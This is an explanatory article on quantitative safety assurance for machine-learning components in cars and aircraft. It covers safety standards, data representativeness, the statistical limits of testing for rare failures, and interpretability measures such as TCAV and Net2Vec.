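# Quantitative Safety Assurance of Machine-Learning Models: Data Representativeness and Expert Knowledge

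## What must be shown before a learned model is given a safety task?

Quantitative safety assurance of machine-learning models is the branch of safety engineering that tries to show, with numerical evidence, that a trained model is safe enough for a stated use, such as braking a car or steering an aircraft away from another. In conventional software, a second engineer can read the rules that a programmer wrote. A machine-learning model has no such written rules, because a training procedure adjusts its internal parameters, or weights, until its outputs match the labels on a set of examples.

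Much of the work comes from the automotive and aviation industries, which have long experience in arguing that their electronics are safe. Two recurring problems are whether the training and test data resemble the conditions in which the model will be used, and how engineers can use what experts already know about those conditions.

### Safety engineering for conventional software

Carmakers follow ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety, which means safety from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. In the concept phase, covered in Part 3 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), engineers define the system, analyse its hazards and draw up a safety concept before anyone designs a component. For each hazard, they judge how often the vehicle is exposed to it, how well the driver could control the outcome, and how severe the injuries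 could be. Together, these judgements determine an automotive safety integrity level from A to D (Borg, Englund and colleagues, *Safely Entering the Deep*, 2018). Level D requires the most rigorous development and checking.

Engineers derive safety requirements from hazards and then follow a life cycle that they draw as a V. They work down the left arm, breaking the requirements on the vehicle into requirements on a system, then on its software, then on individual units of code. They write the code at the bottom and then work up the right arm, testing the units, the integrated software and finally the whole vehicle, each against the requirements at the same level on the left.

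Verification means checking a model or program against its stated requirements. Validation means checking that the requirements and test cases are the right ones, and finding any that are missing. For example, a brake controller can pass every verification test and still be dangerous on icy roads if no requirement covers them.

Engineers present the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They split the main claim into smaller claims until a test report, an analysis or a review directly supports each one, so that an assessor can challenge any single step of the argument. Safety cases are already compulsory in parts of nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control, according to *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025).

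### What breaks when the function is learned

The left arm of the V-model assumes that someone can specify what each unit of code should do. Nobody can do this for a pedestrian detector, because "pedestrian" has no definition in pixel values. Developers can write a high-level requirement such as "brake for pedestrians", but they can't refine it all the way down to the code. They use representative data sets in place of the missing specification, as Paterson and colleagues put it, so any gap in the data is also a gap in the specification.

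The checks at the bottom of the V fail for a different reason. ISO 26262 asks for inspection of the source code and a measure of how much of it the tests exercise. After reviewing the literature and holding workshops with Swedish automotive experts, Borg and colleagues concluded that neither practice carries over to deep neural networks. A network may have hundreds of millions of weights, and a reviewer learns nothing by reading them. High code coverage is easy to achieve but useless as evidence, because a network runs much the same arithmetic on every image, so one test picture exercises nearly all of the code.

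*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by a working group with members from Airbus, Renault, Thales and the French railways, stresses that learning is stochastic. (A trained network that no longer learns will normally give the same output for the same input. The randomness is in which network the training produced and which inputs it receives in use.) The paper traces the gap between a trained model and the ideal function to three sources: the chosen family of models may not contain the ideal function, the training data are only a sample, and the optimiser may stop short of the best fit. Its seven main challenges include specifiability and, separately, the quality and representativeness of data.

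ISO 26262 also covers malfunctions but not nominal performance, a limit that matters more for learned functions than it did for older ones. A detector with no broken part and no programming error can still miss a pedestrian in fog. A companion standard, ISO 21448, addresses such shortfalls of the intended function. Engineers following it first verify the system in known hazardous scenarios, then search for unknown ones, and finally estimate the probability of encountering those that remain unknown.

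The standards are still changing. ISO has since prepared a separate document on AI in road vehicles, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. A third edition of ISO 26262 is likely in late 2027, according to *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025), a set of slides from the vehicle-engineering firm HORIBA MIRA.

### A pedestrian detector for emergency braking

SMIRK is an open-source emergency brake that runs only in a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published SMIRK and its complete safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which makes the system unusually easy to inspect.

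A radar tracks objects ahead of the car. When it predicts a collision within four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to a neural network that draws boxes around pedestrians. If the network finds one, a second network checks the image for anomalies by compressing and rebuilding it. A large rebuilding error means that the image differs from the training images, so the system rejects it. A final check rules out implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes at full power.

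The hazard analysis identified two hazards. Missing a pedestrian is likely to kill, though the driver can still brake. Braking for a "ghost", such as a traffic cone mistaken for a pedestrian, can also kill, and the driver can do almost nothing to correct the error. The team derived numerical requirements from these hazards, and engineers who had not helped train the networks then tested them on 208,884 new images.

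| Requirement | Detector alone | With anomaly check |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections in at least 93% of images, within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians in at most 7% of images, within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections in at most 0.1% of images, within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |

On its own, the detector failed the third requirement. With the anomaly check added, the system met it, but the rate of missed pedestrians rose more than tenfold, which the generous second requirement allowed. In the simulator the full system braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car.

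These results are good for what they cover, but they don't yet establish how much risk the system poses. The team took the 93% figure from a worked example in published guidance and then found it workable in simulation, rather than deriving it from a tolerable number of deaths. The test images contain only three digital pedestrians: a woman in business clothes, a child and a construction worker. A "false detection" here also includes a box that overlaps a real pedestrian too loosely, even though braking would be correct in that case. Borg and colleagues point this out and argue for testing the whole system as well as the network.

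### A collision-avoidance advisor for aircraft

The second example comes from ACAS X, a family of systems that warn of an approaching aircraft and advise a manoeuvre. Its designers compute the best advice in advance for a very large number of encounters and store the scores in a table, which strains the memory of certified avionics. A neural network can replace the table at a fraction of the size. Because parts of ACAS X were not public, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) released two simplified versions for research in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*.

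VerticalCAS gives advice on climbing and descending. Its five inputs are the other aircraft's relative altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose horizontal separation, and the previous advisory. It has nine possible outputs, from "clear of conflict" through "do not climb" to a strengthened climb or descent of at least 2,500 feet per minute. HorizontalCAS gives advice on turning. Its inputs are the other aircraft's distance, bearing and relative heading, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Both aircraft's speeds are held constant. Its possible outputs are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. Both systems are meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

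For VerticalCAS, nine small networks cut the storage from 1.22 gigabytes to 103 kilobytes and gave the same advice as the table 94.9% of the time. These networks leave out the other aircraft's vertical speed because the safety analysis assumed it flies level. For HorizontalCAS, 40 networks agreed with the table 97.9% of the time.

Unlike the pedestrian detector, this case has something close to a full specification, because the table supplies a correct answer for every encounter on its grid. Even so, 94.9% agreement with the table is weak evidence of safety, because the percentage doesn't distinguish disagreements at the border between two equally good manoeuvres from disagreements where the wrong choice leads to a collision. Simulated flights help, but Julian and Kochenderfer point out that any number of simulations covers only finitely many encounters, so they turned to mathematical proof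 instead.

Both advisors have become standard test cases. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) applies its methods to VerticalCAS networks, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) still uses the 40 networks of HorizontalCAS.

### Conditions of use and the data that stand for them

Every figure above holds only under certain conditions. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a system is designed to work safely. For SMIRK, it is a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with a speed limit of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The target operational domain (TOD) is the set of real conditions in which the system will operate, and it may be wider than the ODD. For example, real country roads also have dusk, rain and people walking in pairs.

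An operational profile is a probability distribution that gives how often each condition occurs in use. Engineers usually divide the conditions into bins, and one combination of bins, such as rain, night and city road, is a cell. The failure probability is the chance that the model fails on one input drawn from the profile. If π(c) is the share of cell c in the profile and p(c) is the chance of failure within that cell, the failure probability is the sum of π(c) · p(c) over all cells.

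A model's overall miss rate can depend heavily on the profile. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 10% at night. If a tenth of all encounters happen at night, it misses 1.9% overall. On a test set with equal numbers of day and night images, the same detector misses 5.5%.

Representativeness is how well the proportions in a dataset match those of the conditions it stands for. Completeness is whether the dataset contains every relevant condition and combination, however rare. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, draw the same distinction from European Union Aviation Safety Agency guidance and try out measures of representativeness on data from both collision-avoidance advisors. A dataset can have either property without the other. One night image among a million satisfies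 a completeness requirement, but an engineer can learn almost nothing from it about the failure rate at night.

Representativeness also depends on which population the data should represent. Adult men make up 39% of the Swedish population, 31% of pedestrians in accidents and 57% of those in deadly accidents. Their share in SMIRK's data is 50%, because Borg and colleagues started from the proportions in deadly accidents and then raised the share of women for fairness. The data therefore roughly represent fatal accidents but match the general population poorly.

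### The 2020 survey

In *A Survey on Methods for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning*, Schwalbe and Schels (2020) start from the position that the methods ISO 26262 suggests are not sufficient for learned functions. They sort the alternatives by life-cycle phase and note how mature each is and which types of model it suits.

They place the representativeness of data, the coverage of scenarios, robustness, fault tolerance and new safety metrics under requirements engineering. Development includes ways of making a network safer by design, such as having it report its own uncertainty. Verification consists mainly of formal checks with solvers, programs that search for either a proof that a property holds or an input that violates it. Validation, the search for missing requirements and test cases, begins with the data and goes on to qualitative and quantitative analysis of the model.

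In this scheme, "quantitative analysis" refers only to numbers about a network's inner logic that help engineers find requirements they have overlooked. For example, an engineer might search a pedestrian detector's internal activations for a concept a person can name, such as "leg" or "wheel". If "leg" turned out to matter a great deal to the detector, the engineer would have reason to add test cases with long coats and wheelchairs. A safety case needs other numbers too, and quantitative assurance in the wider sense includes estimates of failure probability and measures of the data.

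Schwalbe and Schels named several open challenges: building more powerful solvers, including expert knowledge, validating data representativeness and model diversity, and developing methods with provable guarantees for inspecting a model's internals. Experts can supply rules for training, name the conditions that tests must cover, or state a prior, which is a probability distribution that expresses what they believe before they see the test data.

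### How AMLAS organises the evidence

The survey catalogued methods but offered no fixed way to combine their results into a single argument. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, sets out how to do this. Its six stages cover the scope of the safety claim, the requirements on the model, the data, the training, the verification and the deployment. At the end of each stage, developers fill in a template argument with their own evidence, and the six arguments together form a safety case for the learned component. SMIRK's safety case follows an earlier version of the method.

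Paterson and colleagues use a stop-sign detector as an example. They start with how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be tolerable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver, and account for how many signs the car will pass in that distance. To take invented figures, if one miss in 100,000 miles were tolerable and the car passed 200 signs every 1,000 miles, it could miss one sign in 20,000. They then set requirements for single camera frames. The detector must find a sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames and report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1%. Finally, they restate the requirements on detection and position as a minimum of 0.90 on a standard accuracy score.

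The weak step is the one from a rate per sign to a rate per frame. Successive frames show nearly the same picture, so a branch that hides the sign in one will usually hide it in the next. If misses were independent instead, a detector that misses 5% of frames would miss ten in a row about once in ten trillion tries. Without knowing how misses cluster, nobody can convert the 95% detection rate per frame back into a rate per sign.

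The York method requires data to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Balance can conflict with representativeness. In the stop-sign example, it means equal numbers of images for every sign in the highway code, although drivers see some signs daily and others hardly ever. Paterson and colleagues list the safety justification of these four properties among the open questions, along with the choice of precise metrics for safety requirements. They also want the verification images to over-represent hard cases such as fog. This is a sensible way to find faults, but the model's failure rate on these images does not estimate its failure probability in operation, because the images do not follow the operational profile.

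## Can testing alone establish how often a model fails?

Testing alone can show that a model fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 inputs if engineers can gather tens of thousands of independent, correctly labelled inputs from the operational profile. It can't show the far lower failure rates required for the most critical aviation functions, because the tests would take impractically long.

### How many tests a claim needs

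Suppose a model fails on each input with probability p, and the inputs are independent draws. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the failure probability is below p, engineers need a run so long that a model failing at rate p would survive it with a probability of at most 1 − C. That condition is (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C, and taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

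Showing with 95% confidence that a model's failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 tests without a failure. For 1 in 10 million, it takes about 30 million. When the failure probability p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the formula for the number of tests at 95% confidence simplifies to n ≈ 3/p.

A single failure doesn't rule out the claim, but supporting it then takes more tests. The calculation must include runs with exactly one failure, so the condition becomes (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05. This gives n ≈ 4.74/p, or about 47,400 tests for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Engineers have to set the number of failures they will allow before they start testing.

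The 95% means that a model failing at exactly the claimed limit would pass only one time in 20, not that the claim has a 95% probability of being true. Good models often fail the test. A model whose failure rate is a third of the claimed limit still has a 63% chance of at least one failure in 3/p tests. To have a 95% chance of no failures, its failure rate would need to be about 1/58 of the limit.

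### The limits for life-critical software

Engineers faced this problem long before they had to certify neural networks. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system allowed to fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. At that limit, its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so testers running one copy would wait more than a million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

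They also examined a popular shortcut, in which engineers repair each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to below 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the requirement, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

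Systems that rarely have to act are an exception. If a system receives one input a day and engineers can test an input in a tenth of a second, the same requirement takes only 1.3 years of testing. Neural networks can also process stored images quickly, but a camera-based detector receives many images a second in use, and someone must collect and label every test image.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used Bayesian reasoning to reach a similar limit. If an observer starts with no opinion about a system's reliability and sees it run for t hours without failure, the observer should give it a one-half chance of running another t hours without failure. Demonstrating a median time to failure of a billion hours therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free operation. A strong prior belief that the system is reliable would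 shorten the test, but separate evidence would have to justify that belief.

Such strict requirements are not absurd. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a rate of one critical failure per billion hours still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general standard for functional safety, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level, while recognising that ultra-high reliability is very hard to demonstrate this way. None of this arithmetic depends on how a program was produced, so it applies equally to a trained network.

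### Driving miles and software updates

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to cars. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a fleet of driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would need 12.5 years to drive that far. As of 2016, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles, according to Automotive Fleet.

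The minimum of 275 million miles is enough only if the fleet has no deaths over that distance. A fleet as safe as human drivers would average three. To estimate its death rate to within 20%, analysts would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Injuries are easier to study because they are more common. RAND, the research organisation that published the report, counted 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would support the claim that the fleet's injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

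Operators can shorten the wait by adding cars to a fleet, but they also change the software. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, notes that the RAND argument assumes an unchanged system and unchanged patterns of use. Those assumptions fail when the software is updated or the cars move to a new city. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini had already warned that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it makes the system. They saw no way to regain full confidence except another long run without failure.

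Suppose a hypothetical fleet drives 100 million miles a year and receives new software every two months, so each version covers about 17 million miles. If there are no deaths over that distance, the result supports a claim of at most 18 deaths per 100 million miles, which is over 16 times the human rate. The same distance provides much more evidence about injuries. Human drivers would cause about 13, so six or fewer would show at 95% confidence that the fleet's rate is lower, if the injuries are independent and the roads comparable.

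Engineers can carry some confidence from one version to the next if they can show that the change was small. This is hard for a neural network because retraining may alter every weight. A fleet's total mileage is therefore good evidence about the developer's record but weaker evidence about the current version.

### Correlated frames and repeated attempts

Frames from the same video are not independent draws, because misses cluster in successive frames, as in the earlier stop-sign example. Statisticians account for this by calculating an effective sample size. If every clip has m frames and outcomes within a clip have correlation ρ, then n frames provide about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones.

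For 30,000 failure-free frames from 100 clips of 300 frames each, the loss is severe:

| Correlation within a clip | Effective sample | Failure probability supported at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | about 7,500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 0.5 | about 200 | 1 in 67 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 in 34 |

These figures are rough, because the formula describes the variance of an average, not the probability of seeing no failures. Engineers also cannot estimate ρ from failures if the test produced none. It is more cautious to count each clip, rather than each frame, as one test, or each whole drive if clips from the same drive resemble each other.

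The bound also holds only for the profile the tests came from, since a detector's miss rate can change with the mix of day and night conditions. Engineers can measure the distance between two distributions, and some bounds extend a test result from one profile to another, but engineers can't derive that distance or such a bound from the number of tests alone.

Testing several versions of a model also weakens the claim. Suppose a team trains 14 versions, each with a failure rate exactly at the claimed limit, and tests each on fresh data. Each version has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 51%. If the team reuses the same test data, the result is even less trustworthy, because the developers gradually fit their model to it.

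### From a system target to a model requirement

A target for a whole aircraft doesn't specify how often a network may misread an image, so testers also need a target for the network. For conventional software, aviation guidelines require a more rigorous development process where failures would be worse, rather than setting failure probabilities. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives a numerical target for a learned component in an emergency braking system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign.

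An earlier safety assessment rated a failed warning as minor because pilots also look out for the signs. It used a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure, and allocated missed signs a probability of 4 in 10,000 per flight. Like that assessment, Pai halves this figure because an aircraft meets two signs on an average flight, which gives 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation.

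The network examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches, and the software confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. The system therefore misses the sign when the network misses it in seven or more images. If misses are independent and each has probability m, the chance of this is

Σ C(12, k) · mᵏ · (1 − m)¹²⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 7 to 12,

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. The sum reaches 2 in 10,000 when m is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at 0.1, which brings the chance of missing a sign down to about 5 in 100,000.

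To check such a rate, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how much a measured average is likely to differ from the true average, whatever the distribution. The number of samples must be at least ln(2/δ) / (2ε²), where ε is the tolerated error and δ is the chance of exceeding it. With ε = 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ = 0.001, the test needs 26,393 independent images. Pai notes that this number is pessimistic. A normal approximation at a miss rate of 0.1 would need about 6,800.

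The independence assumption allows a miss rate as high as 10% per image. Suppose one sign in 100 stands behind a branch and the network misses that sign in every image, while it misses other signs in 9% of images. The network's overall miss rate per image is still about 10%, but the system now misses at least 1% of signs, which is 50 times the target.

Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent, but defends assuming independence as a way to set requirements rather than to verify them. That defence works only if engineers also test complete approaches to signs, as Pai's list of requirements implies. For 95% confidence, they would need about 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign. The per-image requirement is useful to developers, but meeting it doesn't show that the system meets its target. Pai also leaves out false detections and says the present requirements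 are too optimistic.

### Adding evidence from operation

In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) combine test results with estimates of what happens in use. Their example is a stop-sign detector for public streets in Germany that may miss a sign without warning in at most 0.2% of cases. They require 99.99% confidence that the detector meets this limit, so it would have to miss fewer than 149 of 100,000 perfectly labelled images of stop signs.

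Let f be the upper bound on the miss rate from testing, q the probability that the car is outside the intended conditions, d the share of misses that a runtime monitor catches, and s the share of out-of-scope uses that the system detects. If the detector always fails outside its intended conditions, the probability of an unsafe output is at most

f(1 − q)(1 − d) + q(1 − s).

Kläs and colleagues write the first term as f(1 − q − d), which is slightly too low, though the difference vanishes in rounding here. They then add one piece of evidence at a time and work out how large f may be:

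| Evidence included | Largest permitted f |
|---|---|
| Tests only | 0.20% |
| 0.05% of use falls outside the intended conditions | 0.15% |
| A monitor catches at least 30% of misses | 0.21% |
| A GPS check catches 49.5% of out-of-scope use | 0.25% |
| 0.1% of the test labels are wrong | 0.15% |

To allow for the worst case, in which every wrong label hides a real miss, engineers must add the label error rate to the measured miss rate. In the version with tests only, this cuts the permitted number of misses from 149 to 64. It also means that if one label in 1,000 is wrong, no number of further images can establish a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 by this method. A claim of 1 in 10 million would need more accurate labels than human annotators are likely to produce.

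The combined figure is only as reliable as its least reliable estimate, and the 0.05% for out-of-scope use comes partly from expert judgement, so it doesn't carry 99.99% confidence as a test result can. Kläs and colleagues are also wary of relying on general methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Measuring how many of these inputs a detector would catch requires a representative sample of everything outside the intended conditions, which nobody can assemble. They accept the GPS check because its task is narrow enough to estimate how well it works.

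### Estimating failure cell by cell

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022) try to learn more from each labelled input by also testing the model on slightly altered copies of it. They estimate the failure probability with the same sum over cells as before, but each cell is a tiny region of the raw input space.

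They demonstrate the method on a problem set by Siemens Mobility, in which a model sorts points in a square into two classes. It has four steps:

1. They split the square into cells small enough that each should contain only one true class. The closest points of different classes lie about 0.004 apart, on a square with sides of length 1, so they use a grid of 250 by 250 cells.
2. They estimate how often an input falls in each cell. To do this they place a smooth bump on every recorded point, add the bumps together, and multiply the height at the centre of the cell by the cell's area.
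3. They draw random points within each cell and count how many the model misclassifies. Recorded points supply the correct class. If a cell has no recorded points, they take a majority vote of the model's own predictions. If it has points from both classes, they assume that the model always fails there.
4. They multiply each cell's failure rate by its share of the profile and add up the results.

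They repeated this on two more artificial datasets, one sparse and one dense.

| Dataset | Ordinary test error | Unweighted average over cells | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens problem | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the Siemens problem, weighting raises the estimate because the boundary between the classes, where most errors occur, runs through a part of the square where many inputs fall. The larger gap between the weighted estimate and the ordinary test error is more troubling. Dong and colleagues attribute it to the robustness of the models, but if the test points follow the operational profile, the ordinary test error already estimates the same failure probability without bias.

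The majority vote could also explain the gap. Where the model is consistently wrong in an empty cell, the vote treats the model's mistake as the correct answer, so the cell looks almost free of errors. The gap is tenfold on the sparse data and much smaller on the dense data, which fits this explanation. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the vote fails where the model performs very badly.

Their upper bounds also need care. For the Siemens problem, they report 0.4899% at 97.5% confidence, which equals the estimate plus 1.96 times the number they list as its variance. Their formula calls for the square root of the variance. If the listed number is the variance, the bound should be about 0.88%.

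The full calculation is impossible for images. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, and splitting each into just two bins would produce more than 10⁵⁹⁰⁰⁰ cells. Dong and colleagues instead train a second network to compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers, then estimate the profile in that smaller space. Finally, they test a random selection of small neighbourhoods around the full images and take a weighted average.

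This version can expose weaknesses that an ordinary test misses. For normally trained networks on two standard sets of images, handwritten digits and small photographs, the unweighted average error in the neighbourhoods was higher than the ordinary test error. However, every neighbourhood surrounds an image already collected, so the estimate doesn't cover snow if the data contain none. The calculation also ignores errors in the estimated profile and in each neighbourhood's failure rate, because it assumes that sampling error is much larger.

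In the main case study, a simulated underwater vehicle had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its docking cage. The team traced how a misclassification could bring the vehicle too close to the equipment it was inspecting. They couldn't set a numerical target for the system because they lacked data on how well human divers and remote operators perform. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, lowered the estimated failure probability.

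On a real wheeled robot that recognised five kinds of traffic sign, the same training reduced average precision, a standard score for detectors, from 0.98 to about 0.81. The team warned that such a large drop could outweigh the gain in robustness. Both studies cover only how objects are named, not where they are, when they are detected or how they are tracked. Dong and colleagues doubt that any equally rigorous method makes weaker assumptions, and they still consider learning the operational profile from sparse, high-dimensional data an unsolved problem.

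## What can be measured inside a trained network?

Engineers can measure how well a network's internal activations match a concept a person can name, how sensitive the output is to that concept, and how many neurons a set of tests activates. They cannot convert these measurements into a failure probability, but the measurements can help them find requirements they have overlooked.

### Extracting rules

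One approach is to translate the network into if-then rules that a reviewer can read. Some methods search for a local rule, which explains the network's decision on a single input, and others search for a global rule, which holds for a range of inputs.

Inductive logic programming can produce local rules by searching for a logical rule that fits every positive example and excludes every negative one. For a pedestrian detector, engineers might cut one image into named parts, such as head, torso and legs, and make many copies with some parts hidden or moved. They run the detector on each copy and use its outputs as the labels. The search might return "there is a pedestrian if there is a head above a torso", which would show that the legs made no difference in this image. The rule covers only variations of that image. It can include only parts that the engineers named, so if the detector relied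 on the pavement under the person's feet and nobody had listed pavement, the search would miss it.

Validity interval analysis can sometimes prove a global rule, such as "if every input lies within these ranges, the output is 'pedestrian'". The proof starts from the assumption that the rule is false, and each neuron is given a range of possible values. Linear programming then narrows the ranges, working forward from the inputs and backward from the output. If a range becomes empty, no input can break the rule, so the rule is proved. If the ranges stop shrinking before that, the rule is neither proved nor disproved.

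This method doesn't scale to camera images, partly because it tracks each neuron's range and ignores how neurons vary together. Suppose two neurons both copy the same input, which lies between 0 and 1. Their difference is always 0, but a forward pass that keeps only their ranges allows anything from −1 to 1. The backward passes recover some of this precision, but over many layers the ranges usually become too loose to prove anything about more than tiny regions. A rule also needs a range for every input, which means nearly 200,000 ranges for even a small colour image. Few reviewers could understand such a rule, even if it were proved.

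### Finding a concept direction

Concept analysis starts from examples of something a person can name. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the best-known version. For the concept "leg", it works like this:

1. Engineers collect images in which legs are visible and a second set of random images.
2. They run the network on all of them and record the activations in one layer. Each image becomes a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.
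3. They train a linear classifier, or probe, to separate the two groups of points with a flat boundary.
4. They take the vector at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the "leg" side. This is the concept activation vector, or CAV.

The next step is to check whether the network's output rises when the activations move a little in that direction. Let f(x) be the layer's activations for input x, h the function that the rest of the network applies to produce the score for a class, and v the CAV. The sensitivity of that score to the concept is

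S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v.

The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of the class's inputs for which S(x) is above zero. A score near 1 means the concept direction almost always raises the output, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

In an invented example, a layer of a pedestrian detector has only two neurons. Their average activations are 5 and 2 for images with legs, and 2 and 6 for images without. Subtracting the second pair from the first, a simple alternative to training a probe, gives (3, −4), or (0.6, −0.8) when scaled to length 1. For one pedestrian, the detector's score rises by 0.5 per unit of the first neuron and 0.1 per unit of the second, so S = 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.22. For a person in a long coat, the score rises by 0.2 and 0.4 per unit, so S = −0.20. If S is positive for 180 of 200 pedestrian images, the TCAV score for "leg" is 0.90.

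The score counts only the sign of each sensitivity, so 0.001 counts as much as 0.22. It also describes the effect of very small changes in the activations, whereas a parked car that hides both legs changes them a great deal. The score therefore doesn't mean that the detector misses 90% of people whose legs are hidden.

Kim and colleagues compared TCAV scores with a rough measure of what each network had relied on. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions, where a network that had relied on the captions would do badly. The TCAV scores for the cab and cucumber classes closely tracked the results of this test. Fifty people who were shown saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output, correctly identified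 the more important concept only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

### Locating a concept with Net2Vec

While TCAV measures a network's sensitivity to a concept, *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) measures how well a layer's filters can locate the concept in an image. A filter is a pattern detector that the network slides across the image, producing a map of where it responds. Net2Vec keeps only the strongest 0.5% of each filter's responses, then learns one weight per filter so that the weighted sum of the maps marks the pixels that belong to the concept.

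The result is scored by intersection over union, the number of pixels in both the predicted and true areas divided by the number in either. If the weighted filters mark 100 pixels as "leg", the true legs cover 80, and 60 pixels are in both, the score is 60 / 120 = 0.5. Fong and Vedaldi add up the overlaps and the unions over all images before dividing.

They applied this to 682 concepts, mainly in AlexNet, an early image classifier. On average, combinations of filters did better than the best single filter, and for some colours they did up to four times better. In the last convolutional layer, performance peaked at about 8 filters for parts of objects, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. Many filters also contributed to several concepts. An engineer who looked for a single "leg neuron" could therefore wrongly conclude that a detector had not learned about legs.

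A high Net2Vec score shows that the information is present in the layer, but the rest of the network may ignore it.

### Scores that change with the set-up

Even a random set of images produces a CAV, and Kim and colleagues warned that such a meaningless direction can get a high score. They therefore retrain the probe against new random images, typically 500 times, and discard the concept unless its average score differs significantly from 0.5. In one network, this test removed a high score for "dotted" in the zebra class.

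The test filters out noise, but a trivial effect can easily pass it. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 500 runs has a standard error below 0.005, so an average of 0.52 is highly significant. A probe that has learned "pavement" instead of "leg" can also pass, because it may make the same mistake in every run.

With fewer runs, the scores can be erratic. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, note that the same concept and model may score 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another. They prove that the variance of the CAV shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. The variance of the TCAV score may not shrink in this way, because inputs with a sensitivity of zero can fall on either side of the cut-off. Averaging the score over several runs makes it more stable. Schnoor, Said and colleagues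 (2026), in *α-TCAV*, trace the instability to the same abrupt cut-off and replace it with a smooth function.

The choice of layer can reverse the conclusion about whether a concept counts for or against a class. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained a network on artificial images of coloured and textured shapes. The concept "cross" appeared to count in favour of a class in one layer and against it in the next, although probes detected crosses with over 93% accuracy in every layer. Complete disagreement was rare, but for 23% of the combinations of concept and class in the artificial images, and 14% of those tested on a standard photo classifier, at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

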